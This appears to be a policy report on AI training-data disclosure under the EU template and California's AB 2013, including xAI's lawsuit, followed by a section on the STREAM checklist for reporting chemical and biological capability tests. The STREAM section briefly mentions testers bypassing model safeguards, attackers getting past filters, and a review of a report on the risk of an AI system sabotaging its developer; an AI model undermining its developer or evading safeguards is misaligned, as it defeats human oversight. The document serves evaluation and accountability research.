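| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The Phi-4 document was a "data summary card" with a structure much like the template's, but Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft meant it as the legal summary. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The section on user data was missing.

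These grades are good evidence that a small team can fill in the template, but weaker evidence of which developer is most open. Bria says it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information, so Bria had little to get wrong. The researchers also counted optional questions as compulsory, to reward companies that disclose more than they must, so a summary can meet the legal minimum and still lose marks. They scored "correctness" from the documents and could not compare the answers with the training data. They had not yet tested the method with rights holders, regulators or other intended readers.

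The research team offered to discuss the results with the four developers whose documents were clearly meant as summaries. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time of writing, and it promised to address the faults in its next summary. That summary, for version 1.5, left out the details of crawling, and its transparency grade fell from A to B+.

### The count since then, and the grace period

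Maynard, who compiles the summaries into a public dataset, had found summaries for eleven models from seven providers by July 2026. Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined the list, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were missing. Maynard thought the missing companies were mostly relying on a grace period, which runs until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

This explanation doesn't fit, because the grace period covers none of the models concerned. The missing Anthropic model that Maynard named was Fable 5, the company's flagship in July 2026, released long after the cut-off. Mistral released its 3-series models in early December 2025, and Open Future pointed out within days that they had no proper summary. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, with a single sentence about training data.

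Some companies published their summaries before they had to. Hugging Face released SmolLM3 in July 2025 and Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so neither owed a summary for those models until August 2027.

The start of enforcement better explains the timing of the summaries. The duty applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise anyone for ignoring it until 2 August 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, suspected in March that companies were exploiting that gap. OpenAI's dates support this suspicion. GPT-5.5 went on the EU market on 23 April 2026, but the earliest version of its summary that the Dublin team recorded is from 26 June. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. Its summary for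 GPT-6 Astra, its first flagship released after enforcement began, was ready the day before release.

Since then, the number of published summaries has grown quickly. The Dublin team's running list, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, held 80 summaries in early December 2026, including some from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Quality has not risen as quickly. Of the 64 summaries that had been graded, 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness, including all six from OpenAI, all eight from Anthropic and all three from Meta. The seven that earned an A or A+ came from four small developers.

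The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could find none. Google has 14, Anthropic six, and OpenAI and IBM four each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS both came out on 5 August 2025, three days too late for the grace period. IBM is on the list even though it earned every point for training data and other ingredients in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which suggests that a company can be open about its data and still not publish the standard summary that would let people compare it with others.

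The list of missing summaries is preliminary, and some entries may be wrong. Writer's Palmyra X5, for example, came out in April 2025, so the grace period may cover it. A company may also use one summary for several models if the content is identical, as long as it names each one. But most of the 46 entries are too recent for the grace period to cover. In August the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. These included developers that had not published the form, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

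### Why the summaries are hard to compare

Outsiders who want to compare the summaries have to search for them, because there is no official register. The law requires companies to publish them on their own websites and wherever they distribute the model. OpenAI links its summaries from a help page, and Bria put its PDF on Google Drive. When the AI Accountability Lab says that a summary is missing, it means only that its researchers looked and didn't find one.

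The formats differ too. Maynard found PDFs from Google, Meta and OpenAI, a plain text file from Microsoft, and an interactive web page from Hugging Face, where the answers had to be extracted from the source code. The Commission said in 2025 that it aimed to offer the template as an online form, but issued it as a PDF and a Word file. Older versions can also get lost. OpenAI labelled its July summary for GPT-5.5 "v1" and didn't link to the June version, so a reader can't see what changed.

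The size bands separate the models poorly. Of the eleven models Maynard compared in late July, six were in the top band for text, five in the middle and none at the bottom. The top band included both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. Among the developers of these models, only Bria gave a more exact figure.

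The questions about sources are more informative, when companies answer them. Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered yes for all six kinds of source, whereas Hugging Face reported only public and synthetic data. But the template has no question about how much data came from each source, so a company that licensed one small archive gives the same answer as one that trained mainly on licensed work. Google answered only three of the six questions, and a blank can't be read as a "no". Microsoft sometimes wrote sentences instead of ticking a box.

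Nobody outside the company confirms that the answers are true. The AI Office may check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, and can demand corrections or impose fines, but under the AI Act's preamble it should not check whether particular works are in the data. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) scored the section on user data 100% for correctness and 0% for comprehension. The evaluators had no access to the underlying data, so they could judge only whether the answers looked right.

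Some of these faults would be easy to fix. Blankvoort and colleagues want the Commission to run a central portal with an online form, replace some of the free text with structured questions, and give companies examples of good answers. They also suggest asking for the purpose and legal basis of any use of personal data, or a link to the privacy policy. This information would help the privacy regulator answer the question that OpenAI's summary leaves open.

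The best-known machine-readable format for describing datasets is Croissant, which MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, released in 2024. A Croissant file accompanies a dataset and uses a fixed vocabulary to give its name, creators and licence, list its files, and explain what each column or field contains. An extension adds questions similar to those in the datasheet, such as how people collected and labelled the data and whether it contains sensitive information. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the datasets in the Apertus summary, automatically generates Croissant files for many of the datasets on its site.

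A Croissant file describes one dataset, whoever uses it, while an EU summary describes all the data that went into one model. If companies listed their datasets by identifier in their EU summaries, a program could follow each identifier to its Croissant file and find which models had used a given dataset or data under a particular licence. A publisher that found its articles in a public dataset could then contact every developer that had trained on it. A Croissant file can also include a digital fingerprint of each data file, so researchers can confirm that their copy is the one described.

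The fingerprint can't show that a company trained on that file, or that it used no other data. The method would work best for developers such as the Apertus team, which already name their datasets. OpenAI's private datasets have no public identifier to list, and a Croissant file for Common Crawl would not show which of its pages OpenAI kept. To make the commercial summaries comparable, the Commission would have to require more facts as well as a better format, starting with the share of training data that came from each kind of source. It left that figure out in 2025 to protect trade secrets.

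## California's training data law and xAI's court challenge

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. The law covers much of the same ground as the EU template, but it has no form, no size bands and no list of websites. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block it three days before it took effect. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

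### Who must publish, and what happens if they don't

The law applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use or substantially modifies one, whether or not users pay for it. It has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models that anyone can download. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works. The law firm Goodwin (2026) therefore advises companies that adapt other developers' models to check whether the law applies to them. A hospital group that fine-tunes a supplier's model to build a public appointment assistant might have to publish its own training data summary.

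The duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022. The marketing news site PPC Land points out that this includes systems no longer in regular use. A developer must post the summary before it makes a new system or a substantial modification available to Californians. California's *Civil Code section 3111* exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft in US airspace, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It makes no exception for trade secrets, whereas SB 53, California's law on frontier models, lets companies redact them.

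AB 2013 sets no penalty. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. California's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce compliance. When Sokhansanj wrote in January, the attorney general had brought no case and issued no guidance on how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

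### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems at once. The law lists twelve categories of information, and OpenAI touches on nearly all of them:

| Category in the law | OpenAI's statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners' data, and material from users, trainers and researchers | The name of any dataset, partner or owner |
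| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps systems "better understand human language and the world" | What any particular dataset is for |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | The size of any one system's training data |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | The proportions, and any labels used |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain | Trademarks and patents |
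| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | It gains access to some through partnerships | Whether it paid or holds licences |
| Personal information | Some data "may include" it | Whether it does |
| Aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers, without identities) | Some data "may include" it | Whether it does |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques", and steps to reduce personal information | Which techniques and steps |
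| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing | The dates for any one dataset or system |
| First use in development | 2021 | Which datasets this refers to |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Which models generated it |

Some of these gaps come from the law itself, which doesn't require developers to name the models behind their synthetic data and lets them give dataset sizes as general ranges. OpenAI chose to leave others, since the law requires developers to say whether their datasets include personal information and OpenAI says only that its datasets "may include" it.

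The dates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it must have used training data before 2021. Perhaps the date refers only to systems released since 2022, which are the ones the law covers. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a crawling period starting in about March 2013, five years before the date in the Californian statement.

The Californian statement is clearer about users' conversations than the EU form, where OpenAI answered "no" to one question and "yes" to the next. It says OpenAI trains on information that users "provide or generate", and that they can opt out of future training. But a user can't tell from it whether OpenAI has already used her own conversations.

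Anthropic's statement is also general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave details of specific datasets, and Sokhansanj found OpenAI's statement the more general of the two. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues from the headings and bulleted lists that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, wrote its statement. Style is weak evidence of who wrote a document, and an AI-written statement can be accurate. Johnston's broader complaint that the companies aren't taking the law seriously is better supported, because they disclosed so little.

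xAI posted a statement too, even as it challenged the law. It names broad groups such as public internet data, third-party material and user data. For the EU it has gone a little further. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) puts the model's text data in the top size band, above 10 trillion tokens.

Goodwin reports that many smaller developers had been waiting to see what the large ones would publish and will probably follow their approach. If the attorney general doesn't object, OpenAI's five paragraphs could become the working standard.

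### The trade-secret claim

xAI has a plausible account of why even a general summary could hurt it. If the major developers train on much the same public data, as Open Future believes, a company may gain an edge by finding a dataset that its rivals have overlooked. The complaint, as PPC Land summarises it, argues that if OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and xAI would do the same to OpenAI. xAI says it makes employees sign confidentiality agreements and limits who knows where the datasets are, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In its reply brief in September, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

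The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. xAI makes two versions of the claim that California's law takes its trade secrets without compensation, and *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) analyzes both.

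In the more aggressive version of the argument, publishing a trade secret destroys it outright, so the law amounts to seizure. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won this argument over a trade secret. xAI would have to show that the facts in the summary are themselves secrets, not just clues to secrets. For example, a company that has invented a better way to filter data can keep its method secret while saying that it filters its data.

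The other version is that the law interferes with xAI's property so heavily that the state should have to pay. Courts weigh three things here:

- **The economic damage.** xAI says its datasets are valuable because nobody else knows what they are. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much harm, though nobody outside xAI can be sure.
- **The purpose of the law.** xAI argues that the public would find the information largely unintelligible. Hattingh answers that researchers and journalists could use it to look for bias, to judge whether test questions were in the training data, or to assess whether attackers could have planted harmful material there. xAI could respond that a confidential report to a regulator would serve some of the same purposes at less cost to the company.
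- **What the company could reasonably have expected.** xAI says it had no warning when it began building its datasets. But California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and no tradition protects summaries of AI training data.

The law covers models released as far back as 2022, which helps xAI's case most. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which a company may accept or refuse. But a developer can hardly refuse a condition that the state imposed on a model already released.

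California's main defence is that AB 2013 requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Sokhansanj agrees that xAI's claim would be much weaker if the attorney general accepted statements like OpenAI's, because xAI would then have to explain why its own summary would reveal more. But if "publicly available data" is enough to satisfy the law, the summary that protects xAI's secrets also won't tell an author whether her book was used. Summaries would be more useful if California later demanded the names of datasets, though that would strengthen xAI's claim.

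xAI also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague, since a company can't tell in advance how much detail will satisfy the state. The lack of official guidance makes this a reasonable complaint.

### The free-speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How closely a court examines a disclosure law depends on the kind of speech involved:

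| Test | When courts apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that compel speech on a chosen subject | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without an excessive burden |
| The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 Supreme Court case | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, without an undue burden |

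xAI wants strict scrutiny. One of its arguments is that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence show that the state is regulating speech by its content, but Sokhansanj considers this weak. Another is that legislators were partly worried about bias in AI, which is politically controversial. The law doesn't require developers to report on bias, however. xAI's most ambitious argument is that the *Zauderer* test should cover only disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or only speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this would put many financial, environmental and health disclosures in doubt.

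xAI is on firmer ground when it asks how far California's power extends. Under the law, a summary must cover the twelve categories but is "not limited to" them. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. If a state may require any fact about a product that might interest a buyer, it is hard to say what it could not require.

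In its brief, California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports a relaxed test for laws that spread accurate information about products. In its own brief, described in the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that AB 2013 passes that test because the law informs users and doesn't appear to unduly burden xAI's own speech.

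Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), two lawyers behind another brief supporting California, compare the summary to an ingredient label in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*. They point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train an early image generator. The discovery is a strong argument for letting researchers inspect training data, because they found the material by looking inside the dataset. It is weak support for AB 2013, since a high-level summary would probably have described the dataset only as images from the web.

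On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026) reported that xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom". Bernal later paused the rest of the case to await the appeal. The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether to grant the injunction, so even a win for California would leave the constitutional questions open. Developers still have to publish the summaries while the appeal is pending.

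### The climate ruling

On 9 November, nine days before the xAI hearing, another panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled on two Californian climate disclosure laws. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026), a Reuters report, says the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several Californian business groups had sued to block both. The panel was divided and, as in the xAI appeal, was deciding only on a preliminary injunction. Its reasoning is still the best available guide to the xAI appeal, because a published opinion ordinarily binds later panels of the same court.

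SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The Ninth Circuit panel let California enforce the parts covering emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. It blocked the part covering indirect emissions by suppliers, customers and others. It also blocked SB 261, which would make companies with revenue above $500 million report how climate change threatens their finances. According to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 affects about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

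The judges treated a company's disclosure of its own emissions as commercial speech because emissions are facts about its operations that matter to investors. They compared the disclosures to product warnings, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains, and noted that no company has to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. They applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied. They also relied on studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under similar mandatory reporting.

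The judges did not treat reports of indirect emissions as commercial speech, because such reports concern what other companies and people do. They therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the rule failed. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages. The judges doubted that either method would be accurate enough to justify the rule when California could use voluntary reporting or make its own estimates instead. They also thought the link between the reports and investors' decisions was too weak.

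Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges had a different objection to SB 261, distinguishing records of past emissions from predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation. They also objected that a company would have to judge how climate change should affect its business plans, on a politically contested subject and within a framework set by the state.

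Most of AB 2013 looks more like the part of SB 253 that survived. The size of a dataset, the dates of collection and the use of synthetic data are facts about what a developer has already done. Some categories depend partly on facts about other people, such as who owns the copyright in a web page. But the developer holds the data, and the law requires it to disclose only whether protected material is present, which is easy to answer for almost any large crawl of the web.

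California may have more trouble showing that the summaries do any good than it did in the climate case, where it had studies of falling emissions. The judges in that case rejected a third justification, that the climate law would prevent misleading claims, because the state hadn't supported it with evidence. xAI can argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because its developer trained it on "trillions of tokens", and this argument gets stronger as the published summaries get vaguer. The climate ruling doesn't help California with the trade-secret claim, because the judges decided that case on free-speech grounds.

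Requirements to disclose assessments of AI risk are more open to legal challenge than requirements to disclose facts about data. Publishing the results of a test already run only requires a developer to share a record. But a court could treat a requirement to estimate how likely a future model is to help someone build a weapon like SB 261, because it demands a prediction. The comparison isn't exact, because the judges also relied on how politically contested climate policy is, and a state has an unusually strong interest in preventing mass deaths. Whitmer and Rashkovich still warn that a win for xAI would give challengers a plan for attacking every state AI transparency law, including SB 53.

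The climate ruling could change, because the losing side on each point could ask the full court to rehear it or the Supreme Court to review it. The district court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the rule on indirect emissions. If it can't, California could also lose the requirement to report direct emissions.

### Three gaps between disclosure and its aims

AB 2013 could achieve little even if the courts uphold it. Shen and colleagues argue that laws on AI training data tend to fail in three ways, which they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

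The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and what it requires companies to disclose. Shen and colleagues distinguish documents about data from access to the data itself. The documents may describe a dataset's contents or how the developer acquired it. Access may mean asking whether one item is in the training set, seeing a sample, or seeing everything. AB 2013 requires only documents, and an author can't use them to find out whether a developer used her book.

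The law can also be defended on the ground that a summary has more modest uses. Hattingh points out that collection dates can warn users where a model's answers may be out of date. This is true of a summary that gives dates for each system, but OpenAI gives one range for everything it makes, from about 2018 to the present, which doesn't help users in this way.

The disclosure duty is hard to enforce because it is difficult to check whether companies have told the truth. Outsiders can't confirm a summary of training data by questioning the finished model. Even if a developer publishes some of its data, a checker must show both that the developer used the data it listed and that it listed all the data it used. The second is far harder because the checker has to guess what might be missing. Shen and colleagues expect that investigations may have to begin with complaints from data workers, suppliers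 or consumers who know that a statement is wrong.

California has at least planned for enforcement, and a false public statement would give the attorney general something definite to pursue. But a company can protect itself with a vague statement such as "Some of our data may include personal information," which is true whether it holds a little or a lot. The attorney general would do more good by ruling that "may include" is inadequate disclosure than by looking for false statements.

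The impact gap remains even if every summary is detailed and true, because people may not use the information and companies may not change their behavior. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier review of 18 disclosure policies, which found that such policies often fail because the information is poor or companies find loopholes. Whitmer and Rashkovich are more hopeful, arguing that past disclosure laws for food, medicines and cars made products safer. But their medicines example doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because after thalidomide Congress required companies to prove that drugs were safe and effective as well as to disclose side effects.

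The emissions studies in the climate case are better evidence that reporting can change behaviour. They concern a number that a company can reduce and investors can compare from year to year. AB 2013 produces no such number, so a developer that halved the amount of personal information in its training data could publish the same summary as before.

### Reasons as well as contents

Orr makes the same objection to AB 2013 as to the EU template, that a list of contents can't explain a company's choices. Developers build datasets through repeated trials and improvised decisions, and each decision affects later ones. Documentation written afterwards presents this process as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers don't see the alternatives the company rejected or the points at which someone might have objected. Orr borrows the phrase "transparency theater" for statements that satisfy a legal duty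 without making anyone more accountable.

AB 2013 already requires developers to describe how their datasets further the system's purpose and why they cleaned or changed the data. OpenAI's answers, about understanding the world and improving accuracy, could apply to almost any language model. This supports Orr's view that current statements explain very little, but it also suggests that requiring reasons won't help much if companies can answer in generalities.

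Lists of what a training set contains are still a necessary start. A community can't challenge a decision to exclude its language if it doesn't know the language is missing. A regulator can also compare two lists more easily than two explanations, each of which presents its author's choices favorably.

Orr's proposal would also face the trade secret objection in xAI's lawsuit. According to Hattingh, xAI's claim covers the strategies and judgments behind its choice and use of datasets, which is almost exactly what Orr wants developers to disclose. The climate ruling is a second obstacle, since the judges were much more willing to let a state require disclosure of facts than of opinions. A law would probably be safer if it required developers to record their decisions as they made them and disclose those records, instead of writing a justification later. This would also address Orr's complaint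 about tidy accounts written after the event. A regulator could read the records in confidence to protect trade secrets, but then the people whose work or data the company used still couldn't see the reasons and contest them.

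## STREAM: a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers publish far more about their models' test results than about their training data, but readers often can't tell what the results mean. STREAM is a checklist of what a system card should include about each test of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the first version in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025. The checklist is voluntary. A high score shows only that a developer has reported its tests well, so the tests may still be poor and the model may still be dangerous.

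### Why a score on its own is weak evidence

Suppose a model correctly answers 62 of 100 questions about laboratory work, and experts average 54% on the same test. A different 100 questions would probably have produced a somewhat different score, so the model may only seem better than the experts.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true rate of correct answers. The standard error here is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of 62%, with a small correction for the limited number of questions, so it runs from about 52% to 71%. It includes the experts' 54%, so the result favours the model but doesn't show that it beats experts.

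A longer test would narrow the interval. If the model got 248 of 400 questions right, its score would still be 62%, but the interval would run from about 57% to 67% and exclude 54%. But the experts' average also has an interval, which is often wide because few experts take the test. In an invented example that accompanies STREAM, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from about 52% to 72%.

These calculations are of little use to readers who don't know which version of the model was tested. A version with its safeguards switched on may refuse questions it could have answered. If the model refused 20 of the 38 questions it missed, it correctly answered 62 of the 80 it attempted, or 78%. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two products that use the same model, but Fable 5 has filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.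 Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Fable 5's score helps readers judge the protected product, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do after getting past the filters.

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. A model may therefore score low only because the testers didn't try very hard. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research in which single techniques, such as teaching a model to use tools, raised scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

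The number of attempts can matter even more. If testers let a model answer each question five times and count the best answer, a model with an 18% chance of answering each question correctly would score about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with five options would score 67% if scored the same way. Counting the best attempt can be reasonable, because a real attacker could also ask five times. But the attacker may not know which of the five answers is correct, so readers need to know how the testers scored repeated attempts.

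### The six groups of questions

Eight people wrote STREAM, including staff of METR and SecureBio, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and of GovAI, a research institute. Another, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, worked on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They built on a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti of GovAI, had written for weapons tests, and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

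The checklist has 28 criteria. A developer gets half a point for reporting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for reporting everything it requires. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. The information must be in the system card itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test.

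The first three criteria concern relevance to a threat. The developer should say which attackers and weapons it is worried about, which scores would count as evidence that the model has or lacks the ability being tested, and what a typical question looks like. In STREAM's example, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. They would struggle with laboratory technique, so the developer tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments. It decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because a multiple-choice test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence of the ability. A model that got 62 of 100 questions right would score just above 60%, but with a confidence interval that extends well below it.

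Nine criteria cover how the testers built and graded the test. The developer should report the number of questions, the answer format, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded the answers, the developer should describe their qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. If another AI model graded them, the developer should name it and say whether anybody compared its marks with a human expert's, because automated graders can give higher marks to answers from their own family of models.

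The three criteria on elicitation cover the version of the model tested, the safeguards that were active and any attempts to bypass them, and the prompts, tools and limits on time or computing. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise a score. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the training that makes a model stop refusing may also make it less capable.

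For performance, developers should report the average score, and often the best score, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. The best score matters because an attacker may need only one dangerous answer. Developers should also say whether they tried other conditions. In STREAM's invented example, a model averages 47% in the standard set-up and reaches 64% with extra software, more time and the best of five attempts.

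A baseline, the score to which readers compare the model's result, usually comes from human experts. The developer should say who the experts were, how it recruited them, how long they had and what resources they could use. It should also say how it motivated them, since bored or poorly paid experts score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a steady rise in capability, because no single increase looks alarming.

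The last five criteria concern interpretation:

- What did the developer conclude, and which evidence mattered most?
- What results would have changed the conclusion, and did the developer tell anyone in advance?
- How might performance change over the next three to six months?
- How long did the safety team have to consider the results before release?
- Did the people involved disagree about anything important?

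The question about what would change the conclusion does the most to stop a developer from moving its threshold after seeing the results. For example, a developer might tell the UK and US governments' testing institutes beforehand that it will raise the risk level if at least three of five listed conditions hold.

### Details that could help an attacker

A full account of a test of a model's weapons-related capabilities could be dangerous, because a question may name a pathogen and a way to make it more dangerous, and a good answer may be a usable protocol. STREAM therefore lets developers black out parts of their sample question. Its example hides the pathogen, the trait to enhance and about 600 words of laboratory steps. Readers can still see that the task requires a long, detailed protocol and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

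If blacking out details would leave too little information, the developer can give the full version to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement in the system card. STREAM then gives credit as if the information were public. Developers can do the same with commercially valuable methods or techniques for bypassing safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues consulted people familiar with companies' testing before settling on this approach, and changed or dropped criteria that reviewers thought too sensitive.

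The usefulness of this arrangement depends on how much the independent body is willing to say. Readers learn much more if it judges the prompts good enough than if it only confirms that it has seen them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a good model, although it concerns the risk of an AI system undermining its developer rather than the risk of weapons. METR read the unredacted report, commented on the redactions, and found the evidence generally clear but in need of more analysis in places.

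### Three system cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cards all predate the checklist.

Two researchers independently scored most of the tests, but a single researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini card. All three then discussed the scores and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Before finalising their findings, they sent them to the companies' safety teams.

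None of the three cards came close to completing the checklist. OpenAI's met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but on only 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The best reporting from all three cards combined met at least the minimum on 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8.

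| Group | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | No card gave a sample question |
| Construction and grading | OpenAI clearly explained its changes to one test, but not the effect of using an easier version of another |
| Elicitation | Basic information was common, but no card gave full details |
| Performance | On a virology test, Google gave labelled confidence intervals; OpenAI and Anthropic did not |
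| Baseline | On the same test, OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores; Google did not |
| Interpretation | No card set out concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion |

The easier version in the table was a form of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI had the models choose one correct answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both with its recommended method, which requires a model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format. It could hardly have cited SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after the o3 card, but it could have warned that the easier format might hide progress.

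Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took the harder version of the test. Still, anyone judging the model's risks would want to know that it performed roughly at expert level, and Google could have shown this by including a few figures from published papers.

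The lack of sample questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic's card described a set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing whether they tested factual recall or planning. With so few questions, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

The study can't show whether STREAM improves reporting, because the developers wrote their cards before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues also chose cards with relatively detailed reporting, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

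### The biology results for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help people make known weapons, and one with CB-2 capabilities can help experts develop new ones. Anthropic concluded in its November 2026 system card that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific tasks. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths.

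| STREAM group | Reported for the exercise |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Whether the model can replace scarce expertise, which bears on CB-2 |
| Construction and grading | Graders gave each report a composite score and a feasibility score out of 10 |
| Elicitation | Teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools |
| Performance | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
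| Baseline | Graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Interpretation | The model is good at literature review and computation, but overestimates how new its ideas are |

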